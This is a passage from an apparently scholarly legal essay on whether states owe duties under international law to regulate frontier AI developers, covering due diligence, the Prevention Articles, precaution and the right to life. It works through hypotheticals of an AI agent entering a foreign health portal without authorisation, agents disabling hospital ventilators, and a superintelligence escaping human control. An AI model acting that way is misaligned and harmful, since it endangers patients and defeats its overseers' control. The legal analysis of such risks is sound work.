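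But they declined to recognise a general duty to prevent cyber operations in advance. In their view, a state must take feasible measures to end an operation but need not secure every network on its territory against possible misuse. This follows fairly naturally from a duty that depends on knowledge, since a government can't know about an attack that nobody has planned yet.

The refusal matters a great deal for model weights. If every government accepted the Manual, State A would have to act against a gang attacking hospitals from its territory, but it would not have to make the developer secure its weights beforehand, which is the precaution State B cares about most.

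### The voluntary United Nations norm

Governments have been more cautious than the experts. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed by consensus that a state should not "knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. The group listed this among the "voluntary, non-binding" norms of responsible behaviour, separately from its discussion of international law. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, also by consensus.

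A further report in 2021 explained what the norm expects. A state that is aware of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or that has received notice of one in good faith, should take reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) adds that the 2021 report did not impose a duty to monitor everything that happens on a state's networks. (UNIDIR is the United Nations' research institute on disarmament.)

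A parallel United Nations group, open to all states, discussed due diligence at length but could not agree to mention it in its own 2021 report. The first draft referred to it, but the reference ended up in a separate summary of points too controversial for the main text. Kenny takes the two reports as clear proof that states do not consider themselves bound.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The failure to agree shows that states disagreed, and some of them may well have believed in a binding duty. The 2021 experts also wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", so a voluntary norm doesn't cancel a legal duty that exists for other reasons. But the record weakens the claim that custom already settles the matter, because it would have been odd for governments to spend years negotiating a voluntary version if most of them had thought so.

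Digital Watch reports that, near the end of a later five-year round of talks, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence. UNIDIR said in June 2026 that states' views still diverged, including on the duty's legal status, the knowledge it requires and how severe the harm must be.

### Which governments call the duty binding?

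Finland, France and the Netherlands are among the states that take the wider view of the rule. Coco and Dias cite a 2019 Dutch letter to parliament and 2020 Finnish and French papers, in which the three governments call due diligence both a principle and an obligation. Kenny quotes at length most of the states that doubt the wider view, along with Romania, which supports it.

| Government | Position on due diligence in cyberspace |
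|---|---|
| Finland, France, the Netherlands | Both a principle and an obligation |
| Romania | A state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the necessary measures |
| New Zealand | "Not yet convinced" that a specific cyber obligation exists |
| Israel | Not a binding rule for cyber operations at this point |
| United Kingdom | Not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule |
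| United States | Has not identified the practice and legal conviction that would support a general obligation |
| Argentina | No obligation of due diligence in cybersecurity |

The states that doubt the duty exists do not rule out a change in the law. New Zealand's government wrote that if a duty did exist, it should apply only where a state actually knows of the malicious activity, and should require only reasonable steps to end it. Israel's government urged caution about applying rules from a different context to the cyber domain. It noted that national computer emergency teams already exchange information and help one another, but do so voluntarily.

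Israel's point matters because voluntary help doesn't create customary law. A country that shuts down a criminal's server as a favour to its neighbour isn't acting out of a sense of legal obligation. Kenny knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation on its territory because it believed it had a legal duty of due diligence.

The Court held in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment that state practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. According to Kenny, the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise a binding duty. A rule about frontier AI would face the same problem more acutely, because the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doubts that such a duty exists for cyber operations and probably has the most at stake in AI.

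Kenny also considers states' conduct toward each other inconsistent with a binding duty. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Australia acknowledge in official policy that they routinely carry out low-level cyber operations, and even France and the Netherlands conduct offensive ones abroad.

Government break-ins on foreign servers seem weaker evidence than he suggests. They may violate some other rule, but we can infer little from them about what those governments think they owe their neighbours when criminals operate from their own territory. The better argument is that no state claims to have acted out of legal duty.

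There is also a dispute about how to count the governments that endorse a binding duty. Kenny thinks these governments, most of them European, have been influenced by scholars who misread *Corfu Channel*. He may be right about where the idea came from, but a government's statement of what the law requires is evidence of its legal conviction, whoever persuaded it. Ridings treats the same statements as state practice showing that some governments regard due diligence as a duty in its own right.

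### Coco and Dias's argument about AI

Coco and Dias apply the no-harm rule to AI directly. They start from the position that international law is neutral about technology, so a general rule covers new tools unless states have agreed otherwise. They cite the International Court of Justice's willingness to apply old rules to nuclear weapons. States have also accepted that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons.

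They then set aside whether "due diligence" is a rule and regard it as a standard of care found in several separate duties, which together form a "patchwork" of protection. Two of these duties, the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule, apply generally. The others come from human rights law and the law of war. State B can therefore win under one of these duties even if it fails to establish a single, universal duty of care.

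They then argue that the no-harm rule was never only environmental. They trace its origins to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments paid much attention to the environment. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that "there was never an intention" to reduce his topic to ecological questions.

The rest of Quentin-Baxter's sentence is less helpful to them. He was refusing to limit the topic to ecology or to any other subcategory of "activities involving the physical uses of territory". He plainly wanted to go beyond pollution, but he assumed that the activities would be physical.

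Coco and Dias accept that the Prevention Articles are limited to physical consequences, but they think the Commission adopted this limit for practical reasons and that the customary rule is wider. As evidence that custom covers some non-physical harm, they cite revenue lost when boundaries are drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. These examples show that harm can be financial or psychological. They are much weaker evidence that the source of the danger can be information, because people anxious about a reactor are afraid of radiation, which is a physical hazard.

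The argument about knowledge is stronger. Coco and Dias think the existence of a risk is enough to trigger the no-harm rule, and it is well known that AI systems can fail in situations they weren't trained for. State A therefore can't use a model's unpredictability as a defence, because that unpredictability is the risk it should have been managing.

They conclude that states are liable for uses of AI on their territory that cause significant harm to people, property or the environment elsewhere. One of their examples is a test of AI-powered robots in one country that injures people or damages property in another, which comes close to unauthorised action by a model. Other examples are the theft of private data and disinformation aimed at a foreign population, which stretch the rule much further.

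On their account, a state breaches the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. State B therefore could not complain about poor security before a theft, and State A could wait for the attack and avoid a breach by compensating State B afterward. This is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion, in which the Court said that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence in preventing significant harm to the environment.

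The law of war would help State B only in some circumstances. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect the rules of war and ensure that others do. Coco and Dias argue that this duty also applies in peacetime, and covers states that develop, sell or transfer AI that may be used in an armed conflict. States must also review new weapons for legality before adopting them. But the law of war doesn't cover a criminal attack on a hospital in peacetime, and State A isn't adopting a weapon when a private company trains a general-purpose model. Human rights law is also hard to apply, because it mainly protects people within a state's own jurisdiction, and the patients are in State B.

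### The critics' reply

Kenny criticizes an earlier article by Coco and Dias on cyber operations, but the criticism also applies to their work on AI, which relies on the same patchwork of obligations. McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, had already argued that a specific rule of international law can include a requirement of due diligence, and that the only way to tell whether it does is to examine that rule. Kenny agrees, and thinks Coco and Dias have no rule that fits.

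Kenny finds support in the Court's practice of first identifying a treaty or customary rule and then asking how much care it requires. In the *Genocide* judgment of 2007, the judges noted that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another, and said they did not intend to establish general case law for all such duties. Kenny reads this as a warning against carrying a duty from one field into another.

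Kenny also objects to the idea that all of international law applies to a new technology by default. The same United Nations reports that apply international law to cyberspace mention its "unique attributes" and the possible need for further norms. Kenny thinks the default assumption lets scholars bypass the consent of states. He also thinks it doesn't help to divide a general principle into a "Corfu Channel principle" and a "no-harm principle", because each part has even less authority than the whole.

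His best argument is that if states already owed a duty of care about everything harmful that private parties do on their territory, a government would breach international law by failing to prevent a banking collapse that set off a global crisis, and nobody believes that is the current law. Governments would also not need the treaty on business and human rights that they are now negotiating at the United Nations.

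Coco and Dias can avoid most of that, because they need only a no-harm rule that covers injury to foreign hospitals, not a duty about everything. They can even accept Kenny's premise that due diligence must belong to a specific rule, and reply that the no-harm rule is that rule. The dispute is then about how much the no-harm rule covers.

Kenny thinks the customary no-harm rule is an environmental rule and that applying it to anything else misrepresents it. The history is against him to some extent, because the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators referred to property and persons, and the Court used *Corfu Channel* in *Pulp Mills*. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, suggested in July 2026 that the Commission could treat the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention of environmental harm as a more specific development of it. That is much closer to Coco and Dias's view than to Kenny's.

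But Kenny has the stronger argument about what it takes to apply the broad foundation to a new field. Coco and Dias could point to the 2015 judgment, where the Court applied the rule to a road without looking for state practice on roads. A computer attack could be, like the road, a new instance of something the rule already covers, or it could be a new field that states have yet to regulate. States' conduct suggests the latter, because they held ten years of talks on whether the duty of prevention applies to computer attacks and never did so for roads.

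Treaties on communications also leave it unclear whether the customary rule reaches beyond environmental damage. Coco and Dias cite two as specific versions of the no-harm rule: the telecommunication treaty under which states try to stop electrical equipment from disrupting other countries' networks, and the 1936 convention on hostile broadcasting. But states may equally have made these treaties because they thought custom did not cover the problem. Without evidence of why the parties signed, neither reading is much better than the other.

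Kenny also warns that governments could use a broad duty to monitor their networks as an excuse for censorship and mass surveillance. This is a reasonable worry about cyber operations, because any internet user could be an attacker. It is less of a worry for frontier AI, because State A could inspect the few companies that train such models without monitoring private communications.

### The International Law Commission returns to due diligence

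The Commission is now studying this question. The outline for the new topic, annexed to its annual report (International Law Commission, 2024), lists AI development, space law and global health among the newer fields in which due diligence is relevant. This is only a remark in a proposal for future work, but it shows that the Commission's members had AI in mind when they took on the topic.

The Commission added the topic to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur. Her first report, of March 2026, reviews the topic's history since the nineteenth century and raises questions for later study. UNIDIR describes it as a proposal to identify elements of due diligence common to general international law and special regimes, potentially including cyberspace.

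The members debated the report in July. Oyarzábal recommended first making a proper comparison across fields to find out which elements they share, because otherwise the Commission might carry rules into general law "only through distortion". He said that environmental law had produced the most detailed practice and that it was tempting to use this as a template for everything else. He also mentioned that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had stopped its work on the subject because it had no method that worked across different fields.

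He also saw the opposite danger, that the Commission would merely repeat its 2001 articles if it treated due diligence as the same thing as preventing pollution. If it adopted the wider view that some states had put to the Court, it would have to explain how the new text related to those articles without undermining them. A text that took the wider view could make the physical-consequences test much less important to State B, but nobody has drafted one.

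In May 2026 the International Law Commission's official guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, gave its outcome as "Work in progress". The Commission's list of documents for that year, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, includes draft texts on several other topics but none on due diligence. The Commission issued its annual report in September, and on 26 October the General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin discussing the first report. Ridings explains in *International Law Commission* that states have been asked for examples of their practice, which she will use in her second report. The Prevention Articles took 23 years, so State B should not expect a finished text soon.

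### How far does custom cover model weights?

The further the no-harm rule is extended beyond environmental damage, the weaker the evidence for it. A state certainly has to take care that activities on its territory don't significantly damage another state's environment. It very probably owes the same care when harm reaches people or buildings through air or water, as at Trail. Governments openly disagree about whether a state has any binding duty concerning computer attacks. There is a respectable legal argument that the rule covers the security of model weights, but hardly any state practice supports it. Australia, for example, directed its complaints about the Medicare intrusion to a company, OpenAI.

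A binding cyber duty would fit some routes to harm better than others, and it would fit unauthorised model action fairly well. If an AI agent in State A were attacking a hospital in State B, the operation would come from State A's territory, and State A would have to help stop it once it knew of the attack. In New Zealand's view the duty requires actual knowledge, so a company that kept quiet about the attack would delay its government's duty to act.

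Theft is a harder case, because if a gang stole the weights and attacked from State C, State A would have no operation on its territory to stop. State A's fault would be letting the company secure dangerous weights badly, and neither the Tallinn experts nor the United Nations norm requires a state to take such general precautions. If the company deliberately published the model, there might never be a hostile operation on State A's territory, since anyone could download the model and run it in their own country.

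Winning the cyber debate therefore wouldn't give State B what it wants. It needs the no-harm rule, with its duty to look for risks and regulate businesses in advance, to apply to harm transmitted as data. The climate opinion makes that somewhat easier to argue than it was when Kenny, and Coco and Dias, wrote, because the Court showed that the rule can cover diffuse harm and lax regulation of private companies. A court could give reasons for extending the rule to harm transmitted as data, but on the practice available in late 2026 it would be making new law, and State A would probably win.

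A court could most easily extend the customary no-harm rule beyond environmental damage in a case about injuries from an unauthorised AI agent. It could hold that a state must take care when a company on its territory operates equipment that can injure people abroad, without deciding how the rule applies to stolen or published model weights.

If State B believes that the no-harm rule covers frontier models, it could say so without waiting for a lawsuit. Customary law develops partly from what governments say they owe one another, and Ridings is collecting examples of state practice, so State B could write to her with its position. Ideally, it would first check that its own developers would meet the same standard.

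## Can precaution or the right to life fill the gap?

If State B is likely to lose under the no-harm rule, it could turn to the precautionary principle, which concerns dangers that scientists can't yet confirm, and the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) combines the two and concludes that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, because it might wipe out humanity. This argument appeals to State B because it doesn't depend on physical consequences.

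### What precaution requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had made the same case in the climate talks of the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

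The Prevention Articles already include a version of precaution. The International Law Commission wrote in paragraph 14 of its Commentary to Article 3 that prevention could involve acting "by way of abundant caution" to avoid serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty.

The Commission also set limits. If State A has not notified State B of a dangerous activity, State B can ask it to reconsider, but State B needs "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". The Commission cites a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, in which the International Court told both countries to look again at the environmental effects of a power plant. But the Court did not accept uncertain environmental risks as grounds for Hungary to end the treaty behind the project.

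Paragraph 14 helps State B only with gaps in the evidence. It explains Article 3, which covers only activities that fall within Article 1. If the two states disagree about whether a stolen model could shut down a ventilator, precaution allows State B to succeed without complete proof. But precaution doesn't settle whether the shutdown is a "physical consequence", because that depends on the meaning of a legal text.

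### Plausible indications of risk

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies working on the deep seabed. It held that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In May 2024 the full tribunal told states that their due diligence over greenhouse gases that pollute the sea includes following the precautionary approach.

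The International Court of Justice adopted the 2011 wording in its climate opinion of July 2025, calling precaution "an integral part" of due diligence under the duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

The opinion also makes it easier to complain before any harm occurs. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at Toronto, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that some of the Court's earlier judgments seemed to require actual harm before finding a breach of the duty of prevention. The Court has now said that failing to protect the climate can be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not".

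"Plausible" is a low standard, and much of the evidence on AI probably meets it. The Medicare intrusion is more than an indication that agents can enter foreign systems. For attacks with stolen weights, government warnings and the developers' own test results are probably enough. For human extinction, however, Druzin and colleagues rely on theoretical arguments about how a highly intelligent machine might behave, and on a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The two climate opinions concerned a danger that scientists have measured for decades, so they are a poor guide to whether expert worry alone would be enough.

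### The argument from human survival

Druzin and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
2. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
3. A government owes this protection to people abroad if the threat comes from its territory.
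4. AI may threaten human survival, and the lack of scientific agreement about this is no excuse for waiting.

They conclude that states must regulate AI development now. They leave the details to others, but think a state must at least keep assessing the risks and have laws that effectively deter threats to life.

### Is precaution binding outside environmental law?

To support the first premise, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and European Union (EU) court decisions on medicines and other products. They also argue that precaution was always partly about human life, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

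Most of these authorities are weaker than they look. EU law binds only EU members. The WTO agreement permits caution but does not require it, since it provides that a country "may" adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body also held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. State B could use such rulings to defend a ban on State A's models in its own market, but the ban would not stop a thief from copying the weights in State A.

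Druzin and colleagues put the contrary authorities in their footnotes, and some are serious. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that outside environmental law the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel said it knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised the principle as general or customary law. Even Arie Trouwborst, a scholar who reads the principle as a real duty to act, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it was restricted to the environment.

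These authorities predate the Court's 2025 opinion, which strengthened precaution, but only within the duty to prevent environmental harm, where precaution "guides States" in deciding how careful to be. The Court did not announce a separate duty of precaution covering all kinds of harm.

Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, which would require developers to prove that their products are safe. They find this logical because the developer knows most about the danger. Judge Weeramantry made the same point about French nuclear tests in a 1995 dissent. They concede that the idea lacks enough international support, and the Court declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*.

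They propose that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects. This would be extremely demanding, and it would still leave State B exposed to much of the danger, because AI can cause harm without being on the market. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and a thief can copy a model that the company has never sold.

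The first premise is therefore doubtful as a statement of existing law. But if the right to life already covers uncertain threats, State B can make its argument without showing that precaution binds states everywhere.

### Does the right to life cover companies and criminals?

The right to life appears in Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the main regional human rights treaties. It forbids governments to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect life. Human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, so a developer can't breach the Covenant, but its government can by failing to regulate the developer.

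The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says in its General Comment 36 that states must take care to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and may violate the right even if nobody dies. The conditions it says states should address include industrial accidents and high levels of gun violence. An agent's shutdown of a hospital's ventilators would be similar to an industrial accident, and an attack by thieves would be a violent crime. An outside criminal's choice therefore does not pose the same obstacle here as it does under the Prevention Articles.

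The threat doesn't have to be imminent either. In a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities such as a waste site in Turkey and a reservoir in Russia. In a 2008 judgment, it said such rules must cover an activity's licensing, operation, "security and supervision". A rule requiring developers to protect their model weights would fit that description well.

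Other decisions are less helpful. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life" of particular people. In 1997, residents who objected to the licence of a nearby Swiss power station failed to show that they were in "specific, grave, and imminent danger".

Druzin and colleagues read *Osman* as setting a rule about protecting individuals, and the cases on dangerous activities as setting a broader rule about protecting the public. That seems fair, but the people at risk from the waste site and the reservoir lived close by, whereas a stolen model could harm people almost anywhere.

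The Committee's explicit support for precaution is also narrower than the argument Druzin and colleagues make. It appears in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. They extend it to AI because, they argue, the right to life has to be effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of the General Comment, who compared ignoring the causes of a violation to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". The comparison fits stolen model weights, which nobody can recall. But extending precaution to AI goes beyond what the Committee wrote, and a general comment doesn't bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case.

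Even so, the second premise is the strongest of the four. The International Court said in 2025 that human rights are "not limited to specific fields of activity", so State A could not object merely because the activity was computing.

### Does the right protect people in another country?

The third premise conflicts with the usual limit of human rights treaties, which mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. State A has no soldiers or police in State B, so people there would not normally fall within its jurisdiction.

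On this point, Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion on human rights and the environment from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory "as a result of activities originating in their territory" or under their effective control. On this approach, State A needs to control the activity, not the victims, and it plainly has authority over a developer on its own soil.

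General Comment 36 similarly tells states to regulate activities on their territory, including companies' activities, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the right to life of people abroad. An agent that shut down ventilators in State B would probably have a direct impact. After a theft, the impact may be foreseeable, but State A would deny that it was direct, again because the thief chose the target and carried out the attack. State B could reply that the right to life normally includes protection against criminals.

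The Inter-American opinion was about environmental damage, so Druzin and colleagues are arguing by analogy when they write that its principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life. Its phrase "significant damage" also resembles the wording of the no-harm rule. If the Inter-American Court was using that rule to decide which victims abroad a state must protect, State B would again have to show that the rule covers harm that travels as data.

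Other courts and governments take a narrower view. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and many other states. It held that the applicants were not within the other states' jurisdiction, even though those states' emissions might affect them. The United States is a party to the Covenant but has long maintained that its duties under the treaty apply only within its own territory. It has also never ratified the American Convention, the main treaty that the Inter-American Court applies. The US position matters for frontier AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American.

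### From extinction to an attack on a hospital

The fourth premise concerns the end of humanity, not the harm to hospitals that worries State B. Druzin and colleagues mainly have in mind a superintelligent system that escapes human control, which is an extreme form of unauthorised model action, and they say little about theft.

Neither the right to life nor precaution requires a threat on the scale of extinction. The right to life protects each person, and Principle 15 applies to damage that is serious *or* irreversible. A patient's death is both. State B could therefore drop the claim about extinction and rely on the better evidence about attacks on computers. It would lose the argument that the stakes are so high that even weak evidence should be enough, but with better evidence it would need that argument less.

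A threat to all human life also threatens everyone in State A, whose government already owes them protection, so the argument about extinction works even if human rights duties stop at the border. State B would have a harder case over an attack that kills only patients in State B. Such an attack leaves State A's own population unharmed, so State B would have to rely on the third premise, which is the most disputed.

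The right to life does not cover smaller harms such as the Medicare intrusion, the theft of commercial data or most fraud, because they put nobody's life at risk. Nor does it protect property, which the no-harm rule has covered since the Trail award. Druzin and colleagues do argue that after an attack short of extinction, a state must investigate and prosecute the people responsible for the AI system. That duty would help State B after an attack, but it wouldn't secure the weights beforehand.

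### Could precaution also forbid delay?

Regulation has risks of its own. If a new model would help researchers find medicines or help hospitals repair their software, delaying it could lead to deaths. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle could paralyse governments by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". John McGinnis, another legal scholar, applies this to AI. He thinks AI's benefits are certain and substantial, and that governments should postpone regulating AI to reduce existential risk until they know more.

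The right to life can also support this objection. UNESCO has encouraged states to use effective AI systems to improve health and protect life. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would lead to treatments that save 2,000 people a year. A safety review that delayed those treatments by three months would result in about 500 deaths, compared with five expected deaths a year in the earlier worked example of theft.

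Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. Where a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he favours a large margin of safety, with regulators choosing the least costly means of achieving it. That is a good answer for extinction risk, but it is less useful to State B because an attack on a few hospitals may not be catastrophic in his sense, and governments may be able to estimate its probability at least roughly.

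State B has a better reply in Principle 15, which calls for "cost-effective measures". State A can require stronger protection for weights, or closed networks for testing agents, without delaying a medicine for long, so these measures are fairly easy to defend against the objection. A ban on publishing a model's weights is harder to defend, because it would deny hospitals and researchers something useful. A rule that nobody may sell a model until its effects are fully understood is also harder to defend.

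### What State B would gain and lose

Precaution alone does not overcome the physical-consequences test for State B, since it only affects how much proof a state needs under an existing duty. The right to life does, because it protects people from being killed by any means. It would also give State B more places to bring a complaint, since some human rights bodies can already hear such cases, while State B might find no court with the power to hear a claim about precaution alone.

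In return, State B would have to give up any claim about harm that doesn't endanger life, and show that State A owes duties to people it doesn't govern. Its chances would depend on which treaties State A had joined and which body heard the complaint. The Inter-American Court might well accept a claim about an agent that killed patients abroad, while the European Court would probably reject it if it followed its 2024 reasoning. A claim about stolen weights would be less certain in either court.

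People living in State A would not face the jurisdiction problem. They could argue that their government must make the developer secure its weights, because thieves might attack hospitals in State A too. They would still have to show that the danger was specific enough, but if they succeeded, the same security would also protect State B.

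## What would the home state owe if the Articles applied?

If a court, or an agreement between the two countries, brought frontier AI development within the Prevention Articles after all, State A would owe State B several duties, most of which would apply before any theft. These duties concern the government's own conduct. It would have to write rules, check on the developer, grant or refuse permission, and talk to the countries at risk.

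### Rules, inspectors and a permit

The most capable models arguably count as ultrahazardous, because their theft carries a small chance of very grave harm. Article 3 would then require a higher standard of care, including what the International Law Commission calls "a much higher degree of vigour" in enforcement. A country that can host a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it can't afford inspectors. The developer would bear the cost of prevention, and the state would pay for the agency that supervises the developer.

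State A's legislation has to incorporate accepted international standards, which then help others judge whether its measures are good enough. This is easier for a nuclear plant than for model weights, because governments have agreed on much more about reactor safety than about protecting models from theft. For AI, a court would have to consider what a careful government would do, perhaps using the better developers' own practices as a guide.

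To meet its continuing duty to identify risky activities, State A's government needs to know who is training large models, where, and with how much computing power. A compulsory register of large training runs would be a simple way to collect this information.

Under Article 5, State A has to pass the necessary legislation and set up "suitable monitoring mechanisms", by which the Commission meant inspection. Where a private business carries out the activity, the state only has to establish a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. Inspection is part of applying it. For example, a rule that only a few named employees may copy the weights does little to protect them if no inspector reads the access logs.

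Article 6 would change current practice most. State A would have to require its prior authorisation for the activity, so it would have to know about the activity. It would be free to license a company's whole programme or to issue separate permits for training a model, connecting it to the internet and publishing its weights. Separate permits would suit frontier AI better, because the danger begins at a different time for each route to harm.

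Existing businesses need authorisation too, but the Commission thought it might be unreasonable to apply the rule to them immediately. State A could therefore give its existing developers a suitable period to comply and let them keep working while they applied. If State A refused authorisation, the Commission assumes that it would stop the activity.

A major change needs new authorisation if it may increase the risk or alter the risk's nature or scope. The Commission's examples include new production capacity and the "large-scale employment of new technology in an existing activity". A much more capable model would probably count, but a small update that made an existing model more polite would not. The rule also covers a change that turns a harmless activity into a risky one, for example if a company that has only made small translation programs decides to train a large general-purpose model.

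If the developer breaks the terms, State A must act, and where necessary end the authorisation. Ending it can stop training and internal use, because the authorities can order the company to shut down its machines. It has no effect on copies that thieves or the public already have, so State A should demand the strongest evidence before it permits publication.

### An assessment that looks across the border

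Article 7 requires State A to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The developer would normally carry out this assessment under government guidelines, but the Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If a company wrongly assessed its own model as safe and the ministry accepted the report without reading it, State A would also be responsible for the mistake.

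The Articles leave most of the assessment's content to national law, but the assessment has to evaluate the possible harmful effects in other countries. Developers' tests mainly measure what a model can do. Article 7 would also require someone to consider what the model could do to State B, whose hospitals might, for instance, all depend on the same outdated software. State A may not know about that dependence. In explaining the general duty to cooperate in Article 4, the Commission observes that the country at risk may know better than anyone which features of an activity would damage it most. State B might therefore have to reveal some of its weak points to get a useful assessment, which it would probably be reluctant to do.

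As a detailed example of what an assessment should contain, the Commission points to a European treaty on cross-border environmental impact assessment. The treaty's list includes reasonable alternatives to the project, the option of not going ahead, and gaps in the assessors' knowledge. An assessment of a frontier model would have many gaps to list, because nobody knows before training exactly what the model will be able to do, and assessors can only extrapolate from earlier or smaller models.

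State A could assess the model in stages. It could ask for a forecast before training, test results during training, and a fuller examination before the developer connects the model to outside systems or publishes its weights. The Articles don't prevent this, since the duty of care lasts as long as the activity does.

### Notice and consultation

If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, Article 8 requires State A to notify the states likely to be affected. It must also send them the available technical information behind the assessment, including the analysis and the raw data. Those states have up to six months to respond, and State A may not decide on authorisation until they have done so.

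Any of the states can then ask for consultations under Article 9. Article 10 lists what they should weigh, including the degree of risk, the value of the activity to State A, the cost of prevention, and whether the same work could be done in another way. State A might say that the model will help its researchers find medicines. If State B offered to pay for part of the developer's security, it could reasonably expect more expensive protection than State A would otherwise have to require. The list also includes the standards that State B applies to comparable activities at home, so if State B lets its own AI developers be careless, it would be badly placed to demand strict controls abroad.

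State B has no veto. If the talks fail, State A may go ahead, though it must still take State B's interests into account. State B would get a delay, some information and a hearing in good faith. These are still useful, because State A could not claim after an attack that nobody had warned it of the danger to State B's hospitals.

State A might never send a notice, perhaps because it honestly concluded that there was no significant risk. State B can then ask it to reconsider, giving documented reasons. If State A refuses, Article 11 requires it to document its own reasons, and if State B isn't satisfied, the two must consult promptly. During consultations, State B can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. This would be State B's strongest option before an attack, although the words "where appropriate"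 leave State A room to refuse. Had the Articles applied to AI in September 2026, Australia could have documented a request to reconsider fairly easily, because OpenAI had itself reported the Medicare intrusion.

Article 12 requires the states to keep exchanging information while the activity goes on, and sometimes after it ends. The International Law Commission gives the example of a closed nuclear plant that leaves waste behind. A retired model on a backup disk is similar, because someone could still steal and use it. State A would have to keep telling State B about relevant problems with the backup until both thought it safe to stop.

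Article 13 also requires governments to inform the public likely to be affected, including people in other countries, and to find out their views. Governments may choose the means, and may go through the other country's government if direct communication isn't practical. For a frontier model, a published summary of the risks and an opportunity to comment would probably be enough. Article 15 gives State B's patients access to State A's courts without discrimination based on where they live or where the injury might occur, unless the two states have agreed on some other way of protecting them.

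Article 19 covers disputes over all these duties. If the two states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission, with a member from each side and a neutral chair. Such commissions usually hear witnesses and visit sites. One that could read the developer's server logs might establish whether someone had copied the weights, which both states would otherwise have to guess. But the states only have to consider the commission's report in good faith, and the Articles don't oblige them to accept a court's jurisdiction.

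### Emergencies

Article 16 requires State A to prepare contingency plans, in cooperation with State B where appropriate. The Commission mentions early warning systems and national points of contact. For frontier AI, a plan would have to specify who can disconnect an agent at any hour and which office in State B can be reached at that time.

Article 17 requires State A to give notice of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means", which the Commission interprets as immediately after State A learns of the emergency. A government that took as long in a real emergency as OpenAI took to report the Medicare intrusion would plainly breach Article 17. State A can only give notice of emergencies it knows about, so it would need a domestic rule requiring developers to report serious incidents to it at once.

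A theft of weights could be an emergency before any attack takes place. The Commission considers how sudden the event is and how serious the harm is, and accepts that an emergency may be predictable. If thieves took a model that could disable hospitals, State A should warn State B even if it did not know who they were or what they wanted. The theft of an old model no more capable than one anyone could download would probably not be an emergency.

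### Do current laws already do this?

The frontier AI rules in the European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to get government permission before training a model, so they fall short of Article 6, even where they require substantial safety work.

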